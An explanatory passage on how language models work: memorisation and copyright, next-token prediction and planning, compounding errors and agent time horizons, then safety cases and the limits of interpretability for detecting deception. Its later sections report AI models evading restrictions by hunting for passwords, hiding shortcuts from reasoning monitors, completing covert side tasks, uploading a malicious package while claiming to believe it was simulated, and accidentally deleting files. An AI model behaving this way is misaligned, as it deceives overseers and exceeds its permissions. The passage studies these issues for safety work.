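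No American court has yet decided whether a model is a copy of works it has memorised, according to Lemley and Cooper. Some have rejected the broader claim that a model is a derivative work of everything it was trained on, which fits the measurements. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to adopt a functional test, on which a model contains a copy of a work only if it is straightforward to extract that work. (Lemley disclosed that he had previously represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in copyright cases.)

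"Stored" can mean several things, and this test uses the sense of what a user can actually get. It gives a clear answer for *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B, where six tokens and ordinary software are enough to extract the text, and for *Sandman Slim*, where hardly anything comes out. The answer is less clear for *Beloved*, because most of it is extractable, but only by somebody who can supply 800 tokens of the correct text to get the next 50.

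A threshold must also account for how many people use a model. If a passage has a probability of 0.001, one person would need about a thousand attempts to get it, but a million people who each sent the right prompt once would get about a thousand copies between them. Cooper and colleagues suggest that a user who runs hundreds or thousands of prompts to get one infringing passage should bear some responsibility, but that the case against the developer is stronger if a simple prompt is enough.

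Under this test, the same file of weights might contain a copy if a company publishes it, but not if the company offers the model only through a website with filters. VISCHER made a similar argument about personal data. Lemley and Cooper call this result unsatisfying as policy but think it is the most likely one under current law.

If a model contains a copy of a book, it is sound to infer from part to whole that anyone who distributes the model also distributes that copy. Cooper and colleagues conservatively estimate that people have downloaded Llama 3.1 70B a million times, which could mean a million infringing copies of *Harry Potter* unless an exception such as fair use applies. American courts can award up to $150,000 in statutory damages per infringed work and order the destruction of infringing copies.

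The same measurements make it harder for authors to sue together. In a class action, the members' claims have to share the important facts, and whether a model has memorised a book varies between books, even those by the same author. Llama 3.1 70B memorised most of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*, and both writers were plaintiffs against Meta.

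## From one token at a time to what a model can do

People who doubt that a language model can plan or reason often say that it only predicts the next token. This argument starts from a single step, rather than a neuron or weight, and draws a conclusion about what thousands of steps produce together. "Only predicts the next token" can mean that developers trained the model to predict the next token, that the model outputs one token per step, or that it represents nothing beyond the next token while it computes. The claim about training is true of the first stage of training, and the claim about output is true of nearly all current language models, but neither is enough to conclude that a model can't plan or reason.

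Writing one token at a time doesn't prevent a model from settling how a sentence will end before starting it. A novelist who has planned the last chapter still types one letter at a time. The chain rule also turns any distribution over whole texts into next-token probabilities, so producing one token per step doesn't rule out any text, however much planning the text would take. A model couldn't settle the ending in advance if its network represented nothing beyond the next token, but we can't infer that from the output format.

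The training objective doesn't settle the matter either. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares it to evolution, which selected people for survival and reproduction, although someone doing a maths problem isn't thinking about either. The comparison illustrates that an objective doesn't determine the mechanism that serves it, but it can't show which mechanism a given model has.

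Still, we can expect next-token training to produce some information about later tokens, partly because good prediction sometimes requires it. After "Someone who studies the stars is called", the next token should be " an", because the word after that is "astronomer". After "Someone who bakes bread is called", it should be " a". A model that gets such cases right has very probably used information about a word it hasn't written yet. Training also adds up the errors at every position in a text, and later positions use information from earlier ones through attention. Training therefore adjusts what the network computes at one position partly to reduce the errors at later positions.

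Commercial chatbots go through further training with other objectives. In reinforcement learning, a program or another model scores a complete response, and training makes all its tokens more or less likely depending on the score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits this kind of training with the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check solutions.

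### A rhyme chosen in advance

Researchers can test whether a model represents anything beyond the next token. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, completes rhyming couplets. One prompt gave a first line about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". The model's most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise most of the line and look for a rhyme only at the last word.

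To trace where "rabbit" came from, the researchers trained a substitute with 30 million features for the model's feed-forward neurons. They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They then intervened in the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the words in the middle of the line changed to ones that suited "habit". When they suppressed the features for both words and added one for "green", the probability of the last word changed only when they did this at the line break.

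In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected the feature for "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. After a first line ending in "gentle light", for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The line makes sense and leads naturally to "green", but it no longer rhymes. (One of the successes they print for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may stand for the animal as much as the word.)

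As with the sentiment neuron, suppressing a "rabbit" feature that was already active is better evidence of what the model normally does than artificially activating a feature. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. They also say that their tracing method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are successes. The planning results refute the claim that language models represent nothing beyond the next token, since that takes only one clear counterexample, but they are much weaker evidence of how often models plan.

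Later work has looked at more models. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) proposes a strict criterion for planning, which requires a representation of a future token to be active early and to influence the tokens leading up to it. *What's the plan?* (2026) uses simpler interventions on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, and finds that intervening at the end of the first line can change the rhyme of the second.

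*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) casts more doubt on whether models choose the words in between to suit the rhyme. In Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion weights, intervening on rhyme features changed both the final rhyme and the middle of the line. The researchers then gave the models the changed middle without the intervention. If the models had chosen those words to lead to the new rhyme, they should have gone on to produce it, but nearly 60 per cent of the time they returned to the original one. The researchers conclude that these models plan forward, by holding on to a rhyme, but not backward, by choosing earlier words to suit it.

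*Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word, which came on average eight tokens after the line break. The probes did far better at the line break, or at the last word before it, than at later positions in the second line. In smaller models this information was weaker or missing. The paper calls such representations "planning-compatible", a suitably careful term for evidence from probes. There is now fairly broad evidence that models represent a rhyme in advance, but the evidence that they build the sentence backwards from it still comes mainly from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

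### What next-token training can fail to teach

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), by Bachmann and Nagarajan, gives sceptics a better argument. It examines whether next-token training teaches a model the right predictions, leaving aside the errors the model makes while writing. The test uses a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading out from a centre. The model gets the list of connections in scrambled order, plus the centre and the end of one arm, and has to write out the path from the centre to that end.

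Only the first step is hard, because once the path has entered an arm, each node has a single onward connection. To choose the right arm, the model has to trace the whole path before writing any of it. But during training it predicts each node with the correct earlier nodes in front of it, so it can get every node except the first by looking up one connection. It learns that shortcut, and the one remaining hard token is too weak a signal to teach it the search. The trained networks chose an arm at random, so with five arms they were right 20 per cent of the time.

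The networks were complex enough for the task. They learnt it easily when they had to write the path in reverse, because each step from the goal back to the centre is a lookup. The failure came from the training objective, or more exactly from showing the model the correct answer so far.

The result shows that next-token training can fail to produce planning even where the network could carry it out. The networks were trained on one artificial puzzle, so it doesn't show that large models can't plan. The rhyming experiments don't refute this finding, because a couplet needs only one of many suitable words, not a search through a chain of dependent steps. Reinforcement learning removes this particular shortcut, because a model gets no reward for following the wrong arm correctly, but that doesn't mean it teaches the model to search.

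### Letters inside tokens

"It sees tokens, not letters, so it cannot spell" is a similar argument. The premise is true. The network receives "ogen" as the number 6644, and nothing about that number shows that the token has four letters or begins with an "o". But the conclusion follows only if the model has no other source of information about letters.

Tokens do make some tasks harder. A program that reads characters can count the times "e" occurs in "gelogen" by going through them one by one. A language model has to know that the tokens " gel" and "ogen" each contain one, and add them up. It must have learnt which letters each token contains separately for each token, from text that seldom spells words out.

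Training text does sometimes show how a token is spelled, though. It contains dictionaries, abbreviations, misspellings and names that somebody spells aloud. Tokenizers also split the same word differently depending on a capital letter or a preceding space, which gives the model more evidence about its spelling. In *What Do Tokens Know About Their Characters and How Do They Know It?* (2022), Kaushal and Mahowald trained probes to tell from a token's embedding whether the token contains a given letter. The probes did well above chance, and generally did better on larger models. So the row for "ogen" in the embedding table probably carries some information about the token's letters, even though it carries none about Mia Müller.

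Rhyming depends on related information. Lindsey and colleagues found features for words containing an "ab" sound. Their "green" feature also responds to misspellings of "green", which usually consist of different tokens. The rhyme features in Qwen-3 respond to short tokens that share a vowel at the start or a consonant at the end.

A model can have information about a word's letters without being able to use it well. Edman, Schmid and Fraser found in *CUTE* (2024) that language models of the time could mostly spell words out, but did much worse when they had to insert, remove or swap letters. Two remedies are now routine: a model can write the word with spaces between the letters, which makes each letter its own token, or write a line of code that counts them. In 2026 the argument therefore applies mainly to a model that answers immediately, without either remedy. Even then, it explains why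 a mistake is likely but doesn't show that a correct answer is impossible.

### LeCun's error argument

A more ambitious argument accepts that a model may plan and holds that it will fail anyway, because small errors accumulate. LeCun (2024), then Meta's chief AI scientist, put it on a slide at Harvard under the statement "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed". ("Auto-regressive" means that each token depends on the ones before it.) Let $e$ be the probability that a token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

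$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With $e = 0.001$, this gives 37 per cent for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005 per cent for 10,000. According to the slide, the problem isn't fixable without a major redesign. The trade publication PPC Land reported that LeCun made the same claim at New York University in September 2025.

The formula assumes that the error rate is the same for every token and task, and that errors are never repaired. People usually list independence as a premise too, and Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun himself called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Independence is not strictly needed if $e$ is constant and is defined as the chance of a fatal error given that none has happened yet. But independence can fail because errors cluster in certain tasks, and this clustering makes a large difference, as the third row of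 this table shows. Every row has an average error rate of 0.001 over the first 1,000 tokens.

| Assumption | Success over 1,000 tokens | Success over 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, no repair | 37% | 0.005% |
| Rate falls to 0.0001 after the first 1,000 tokens | 37% | 15% |
| Half of the tasks have a rate of 0.002, the other half zero | 57% | 50% |
| Constant rate, 99% of errors repaired | 99% | 90% |

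Repair has this effect only if the model fixes nearly all of its errors. If it fixes 90 per cent instead of 99, its chance of success over 10,000 tokens is only 37 per cent.

Under LeCun's definition of $e$, errors can't be repaired, because no continuation can bring a text back once it has left the set of correct answers. But this also means that a false step in a calculation doesn't count as an error if the model corrects it three lines later, at least where a corrected answer is acceptable. So $e$ may be far smaller than the rate of visible mistakes, and anyone who estimates it from visible mistakes needs the separate claim that models don't recover from them. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, takes much the same view, that the algebra is fine and the open question is whether errors are independent and unrecoverable in the systems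 people run.

Even if the error rate per step, $e$, were constant and errors were never repaired, the models wouldn't be "doomed". The chance of success falls to 50 per cent after about $0.69/e$ steps, so halving the error rate doubles that length. It is 69 steps at an error rate of 1 per cent and 693 at 0.1 per cent. The formula implies a limit for any fixed $e$, but it gives no reason to think that $e$ will stay fixed as models improve.

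### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

The best-known data on long tasks come from METR, a research organisation that gives AI agents software tasks and records how long the tasks take human experts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time.

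At first these data seemed to support something like LeCun's formula. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) showed that a constant chance of failing during each minute a task would take a human fitted them about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter fewer. Each agent then has a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. For example, an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25 per cent chance of completing a two-hour task. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which have to succeed, and that agents weren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

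If the failure rate is constant, the horizon for 80 per cent success should be about a third of the horizon for 50 per cent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered within the margin of error. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper, puts the 80 per cent horizons at between a quarter and a sixth of the 50 per cent ones across models, which fits less well. It also reports, based on failed runs, that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them.

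Other evidence supports the formula more directly. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) covers 10,664 runs on tasks of adjustable length. A geometric decline, which is LeCun's curve with steps in place of tokens, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then collapsed. The type of task affected the rate of decline almost as much as the choice of model, so a model has no single $e$.

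A model's earlier errors can also make later ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named some words at every turn and asked for a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, but accuracy at each step still fell as it went on. When the researchers put more wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes afterwards. Larger models still showed this effect, but models trained to reason before answering did not.

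Some models are most likely to make mistakes when they have just made one. This doesn't lower the chance of a perfect run, which depends only on how likely a model is to err when it hasn't yet made a mistake. But it makes errors harder to repair, because an agent needs to work most carefully just after it has gone wrong.

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis that the failure rate is constant. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* relies on a new analysis of METR's data, which fits a curve that lets the failure rate rise or fall over time. The best fit had a falling rate for every AI model, and an even faster fall for humans. That would mean that an agent that gets through the first hour of a task without failing is less likely to fail in the second hour than it was in the first.

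In a footnote to a 2025 paper, Ord had already given a reason to distrust this kind of result. Suppose that, at every length, half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of eight hours for an agent, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent succeeds on 71 per cent of one-hour tasks. If the failure rate were the same for all tasks, it would succeed on 6 per cent of eight-hour tasks, but it succeeds on 25 per cent, nearly all of them easy. The failure rate seems to fall with length even though it is constant within each task.

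Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this problem is general. However precisely one measures the curve of success against task length, it can't show that the failure rate falls within a task. Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether it does. If the rate is constant, two runs of an eight-hour task are as likely to both succeed as one run of a 16-hour task of the same kind. In the example, both probabilities are 12.5 per cent. If the rate fell during a task, the 16-hour run would succeed more often, because failure would be less likely in its second eight hours than in a new eight-hour run.

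Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no evidence of a falling rate in any model. For the five strongest models in the older of two data sets, the results point to a rising rate. In the newer set, the results were unclear for all ten of the strongest models when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. These findings depend on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, including that a longer task behaves like a shorter one carried on for more time. Another possible explanation is that difficulty grows faster than human working time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) makes this plausible for part of the range, since it finds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for models than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks.

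So nobody yet knows whether the failure rate rises, falls or stays constant as a task goes on, though it is certainly much lower than it was. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours in March 2026, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Reporting on that update in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites The Information for the claim that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

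If a working week is 40 hours and the figure is a 50 per cent horizon, that is about 40 times the 59 minutes of early 2025. Assuming a constant failure rate within a task, agents now fail about one fortieth as often per human-minute. The exact lengths are unreliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of that analysis, and horizons wouldn't double steadily if the error rate couldn't be reduced.

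### A proof of 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled it without errors, and several independent checkers accepted it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 files passed. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a second, separately written checker on the 1,484,729 declarations on which the results depend and found no errors.

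By LeCun's formula, applied to lines instead of tokens, the error rate would have to be about one in 25 million lines for even a 50 per cent chance that all 17 million lines are correct. It is hard to believe any model writes that accurately unaided. It doesn't need to, because Lean rejects a step that doesn't follow and reports where the problem is, so the model can rewrite the step before building on it. If the checker catches every invalid step, a higher error rate makes the work slower and more expensive but doesn't put a mistake into the finished proof.

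A defender of LeCun could reply that the formula is about a model writing alone, whereas this system also included a checker and a mathematician who guided the work. That is a fair objection, and the formula may describe unaided writing reasonably well. But then the conclusion applies only to unaided writing, and people increasingly use models with tools that test the models' output. Adding a checker also isn't the "major redesign" that the slide calls for, since the network still outputs one token at a time.

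Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. To check the meaning, the Lean community relied on a version of the hypothesis that was already in its shared library and that experts had examined. It then used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement.

Most writing can't be checked automatically the way Lean checks proofs. When a model writes a biography or a legal opinion, whether errors get fixed depends largely on whether the model or a reader notices them. METR's latest results are consistent with this difference, though they don't isolate its effect. Newsroom America reports that models have continued to improve on tasks that can be checked automatically, but did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new tests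 of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Accumulated errors may not be the main problem there, because a short design can be free of errors and still not be worth using.

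## Inspecting components to argue that a model is safe

A model can finish a long task without mistakes and still do harm, for instance by deceiving the people it works for. Its answers may not reveal this, because a good deceiver gives the answers that people hope to see, so researchers have looked for signs of deception inside the network. But a model may still be deceptive even if none of the features they have linked to deception is active.

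### Safety cases

In Britain, the operator of a nuclear plant or an offshore oil platform has to write a safety case, a structured argument that the installation is safe enough for its stated use. It starts with a main claim, for example that a lift is safe for passengers in a particular hospital, and divides it into smaller claims until each has evidence behind it, such as a test of the brakes. The argument explains why the smaller claims, if true, are enough to establish the main one, so a critic can challenge either the evidence or the reasoning from it to the main claim.

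A claim that a hospital lift is safe has to mention the hospital, because the same lift might not be safe in a mine. The engineer Nancy Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety belongs to a whole system in its setting. Testing a valve can show that it is reliable, but its safety depends on the plant around it.

One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. In the most likely explanation, no component broke. The legs jolted as they unfolded, which made their sensors signal a touchdown. The software then shut down the engines, as it was supposed to do after landing, while the craft was still in the air.

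An honest model can also be unsafe. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally deleted files by accident in testing. Such deletions involve no deception, and while they are a nuisance on a test machine, they could be a disaster on a hospital's servers. The claim that a model isn't deceiving anyone is therefore only one of the claims that a safety case needs.

The same inference can fail when it goes from safe agents to a safe team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) found that teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent, largely because agents in a team check less and more often ignore or deflect problems.

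### What developers claim from internal evidence

AI developers often call their safety arguments risk reports. Anthropic published a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 in October 2025, along with a review by METR (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic's February 2026 report covers Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR (2026), Anthropic claims that its current training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own. It also claims that an assessment using simulated scenarios, interpretability, monitoring of real use and outside tests found no evidence of such goals.

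"We found no hidden goals" supports "there are none" only if the assessment would have found them. Anthropic states this premise openly and argues for it, claiming that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from such an assessment. A model that gets dates wrong and deletes files probably couldn't keep up a pretence through huge numbers of monitored conversations. When researchers told it to complete a side task secretly while seeming to work only on the main one, it succeeded 18 per cent of the time with its reasoning monitored. (Anthropic doesn't consider this test strong evidence.)

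Evidence from inside the network plays a modest part in this argument. Anthropic says it doesn't understand its models' internal states well enough for a "definitive assessment" based on studying the model in isolation, and compares this to neuroscience, which can't yet rule out deception in a person either. Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks studying Opus 4.6, and Anthropic considers it "likely, though not certain" that they would have caught misaligned goals that were active in many kinds of situation. It doesn't think they would probably have caught misalignment that appears only in particular situations they didn't study.

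Anthropic was similarly cautious in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. It was "further reassured" by what it calls a limited amount of internal investigation of recent models. It judged the overall risk to be very low, but higher than for previous models.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of incidents involving Mythos Preview, reports that features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active during episodes in which the model did things like searching for passwords to get around restrictions. This inference from active features doesn't require a complete list of them.

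### The argument from inactive features

Inactive deception features show that a model was not deceiving only if the list of those features is complete, their labels are right, and the model has no way to deceive that leaves them all inactive. None of these documents relies on the argument in this bare form, but anyone who treats inactive features as evidence of honesty relies on some version of these premises.

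Researchers mostly list a model's features by using sparse autoencoders to find candidates, but these lists can be incomplete. Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but their largest autoencoder had features for only about 60 per cent of them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on synthetic data whose true features were known, and they recovered only 9 per cent of those features. The true features of real models are unknown, so nobody can calculate the percentage for Claude or Gemini.

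An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well and still be missing features. Somebody who inspects its features sees only what is in $\hat h$, the reconstruction of the activations $h$, and not the error $h - \hat h$. If the autoencoder lacks a feature that is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens with strength $f$, the omission adds roughly $pf^2$ to the average squared error. For a feature that is active on one token in a million, with a strength equal to the typical length of an activation vector, that is only about a millionth of the activations' average squared length. Deception by a deployed model might well be that rare, and training would then barely penalize the autoencoder for lacking a feature for it.

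In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether autoencoders work well enough in practice to detect harmful intent in users' prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals. They then tested the detectors on another 3,850 prompts, which included unfamiliar jailbreaks and innocent requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question.

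A linear probe on the full activations was almost perfect, including on the unfamiliar prompts. No single autoencoder entry could fit the training examples. About 20 entries together could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

A linear probe trained on $\hat h$ instead of $h$ was also significantly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Some of the information about harmful intent was therefore in the error, so inspecting the entries would not have revealed it.

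Smith and colleagues leave open whether the autoencoder failed to learn a concept that the model has, or whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent and the probe combined many others. Either way, a monitor based on a single "harmful intent" entry would have missed harmful prompts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) likewise found that simpler methods matched autoencoders on tasks that had looked promising for autoencoders. But Smith and colleagues did find autoencoders useful for exploring data, because they revealed accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts.

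Inspecting neurons instead would avoid the reconstruction error, since a network's neurons are all known. This is an advantage if Cammarata is right that most neurons are understandable. But a network may have no single neuron for deception, because it could represent deception through a combination of broader neurons, as a model can represent Canberra.

### What a deception label means

Labels based on a feature's strongest examples can mislead about its other activity. A feature labelled "deception" may respond to passages about deception rather than to deception by the model. It may be active when a model honestly summarises a novel about a con man, and inactive when the model does deceive. To test whether the feature tracks the model's own deception, researchers need examples in which they know that the model was deceiving.

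*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that researchers lack examples of strategic deception that they are reasonably confident about. They can tell a model to lie, but a model that lies on instruction may be doing something quite different from one that misleads people for reasons of its own. Without examples of the second kind, it is hard to see how researchers could test whether a detector would catch it.

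The success of linear probes on harmful prompts doesn't carry over easily to deception, because probes need labelled examples to learn from. People can read a prompt and label it as harmful, but they can't label a conversation by whether the model was secretly deceiving them. Autoencoders need no labelled examples, so they looked promising for this problem, but they may leave out the feature one is looking for.

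A model might also mislead people without representing deception. If graders give higher scores to reports that omit failed tests, training could teach a model to write such reports simply because that style scores well. Whether to call this deception is partly a matter of definition, but the reports still mislead people who rely on them, so a safety case has to cover them.

Suppressing the known deception features and checking whether behaviour changes wouldn't show whether the model is safe, because other components may make up for the loss, as they do when researchers remove attention heads.

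### Nanda on proving absence

Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to think that interpretability research was a realistic way to make safeguards highly reliable. The argument was that a deceptive AI can easily fake what it says, but its internal processes would be much harder to fake. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) calls this an isolated demand for rigour, because it holds behavioural tests to a standard that internal methods don't meet either, given superposition and the errors in current tools.

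One of Nanda's reasons is that it is hard to prove a negative. Researchers who find no deception circuit may have missed one, and it is unclear whether they would have to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of the model to be sure. Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe, and doubts that any known method can provide that for AI far more intelligent than people. Nanda is less pessimistic about earlier systems and is unsure what future research will achieve.

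To get round this problem, a reader of Nanda's essay suggested that anyone who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could run just that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception in it. This is clever because it makes the list complete by construction. A second reader agreed in principle but knew of no explanation that accounted for more than about 20 to 50 per cent of the part of a model it covered, and those parts were tiny. The neuron descriptions of Tigges and colleagues suggest that explanations have improved, though they used a different measure. Another objection was that the part people think they understand could still contain the deception, either in the exact values of its entries or in entries that don't quite mean what their labels suggest.

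### How much an absence of alarms is worth

Incomplete lists and doubtful labels don't make inactive features worthless as evidence. They make them weaker, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Let $\pi$ be the probability that a model is deceptive before anyone inspects it, $m$ the probability that a detector gives no alarm if the model is deceptive, and $s$ the probability that it gives no alarm if the model is honest. Then

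$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid \text{no alarm}) = \frac{\pi m}{\pi m + (1-\pi)s}$$

If 100 of 1,000 models are deceptive, and a detector misses 10 per cent of the deceptive models and raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of the honest ones, it will raise no alarm for 10 deceptive models and 891 honest ones. The probability that a model that triggers no alarm is deceptive is therefore 10 out of 901, or 1.1 per cent, down from 10 per cent before the test.

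If the detector's list of features is incomplete and it really misses half of the deceptive models, it gives no alarm for 50 of them. The probability that a model with no alarm is deceptive is then 50 out of 941, or 5.3 per cent. The absence of an alarm therefore reduces the probability of deception by slightly less than half, although it seemed to make deception nine times less likely. If the detector looks at the wrong features and misses every deceptive model, the absence of an alarm is no evidence of honesty.

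Alarms are much less sensitive to missing features. The better detector gives 90 correct alarms and 9 false ones, so an alarm raises the probability of deception to 91 per cent. A detector that misses half the deceptive models gives 50 correct alarms and the same 9 false ones, so the probability is still 85 per cent. The reliability of an alarm depends mainly on the false alarm rate, and so on whether the labels are right. If the better detector gave an alarm for 10 per cent of honest models, half of its alarms would be false. The concealment features active in Mythos Preview are therefore informative even if the list of features is far from complete, provided that they mean roughly what researchers think they mean.

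Nobody knows the miss rate $m$ for real deception. Researchers estimate it by planting a problem in a model and checking whether an audit finds it. In one exercise described by Anthropic, an automated audit of behaviour caught seven out of ten versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had instructions to behave oddly. A miss rate of 30 per cent would give 3.3 per cent in the calculation above. But with only ten cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 7 and 65 per cent, which would give about 0.7 to 7 per cent. A newer model that tried to avoid detection could also be harder to catch than an older one with planted quirks.

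### Written reasoning as a part of the whole

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not cover everything the model is doing. Because it is in plain language, readers can easily assume it is complete and conclude that a model took no improper shortcut if none appears in it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

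Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the run as small and not part of any production model. The 61 per cent refers to how often terms related to cheating appeared in the reasoning. Over the same period, signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 per cent.

If those signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Much of the drop in terminology must therefore have come from the model discussing its shortcuts less, not from taking fewer. Anyone who judged behaviour by the reasoning would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, talk of cheating stayed roughly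 constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

Written reasoning can also contain statements that don't fit what the model does. During a cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic found that the environment contained clear evidence that it was the real internet, and that the model's actions were consistent with knowing this. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions.

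In its February report, Anthropic says it has little confidence that any leading model's reasoning text is complete and accurate. It makes a much weaker claim, that a model can't use information in long step-by-step reasoning without writing it down legibly. Any reasoning the model doesn't write down has to go through the network's internal computation at each token, which limits how sophisticated it can be.

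This claim can be tested, unlike "what isn't written didn't happen". Replacing Opus 4.6's reasoning with a paraphrase did not make it worse at mathematics, so its wording apparently contained no hidden code in that domain. But meaningless filler such as "1 2 3" in place of reasoning helped it slightly, so it can do some useful computation that its text doesn't reflect. Anthropic expects this computation to be much weaker than written reasoning, because it can't proceed step by step from one token to the next.

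### Adding up partial evidence

A defender of internal evidence can accept all these limits and argue that no single method needs to be decisive. Anthropic relies on "converging sources of evidence", and Nanda values interpretability as a source of "de-correlated signal", meaning it may catch cases that other methods miss. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda calls for a portfolio of methods and singles out probes as a simple technique that works.

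The same formula shows why this is a good reply. The table again starts from a 10 per cent probability of deception and covers the case where no method gives an alarm. Each method misses half of the deceptive models and gives a false alarm for 1 per cent of honest ones.

| Methods used | Probability of deception after no alarm |
|---|---|
| One | 5.3% |
| Two, independent | 2.8% |
| Four, independent | 0.7% |
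| Four, which all miss the same 30% of deceptive models | 3.4% |

Four mediocre methods are better than the single good detector, which left a 1.1 per cent probability that the model is deceptive, but only if the four fail independently. In the last row, each method still misses half of the deceptive models, but all four miss the same 30 per cent, and only their other misses are independent. This makes the final probability nearly five times as high as it would be if all the misses were independent. Adding more methods with the same blind spot wouldn't catch the models that all four miss.

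Anthropic carefully describes its sources of evidence as "often independent". The biggest challenge it names is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. This could affect several methods at once, because researchers who inspect activations during a test see only what the network does when it may have recognised the test. Real usage data helps, since a model is less likely to treat ordinary work as a test.

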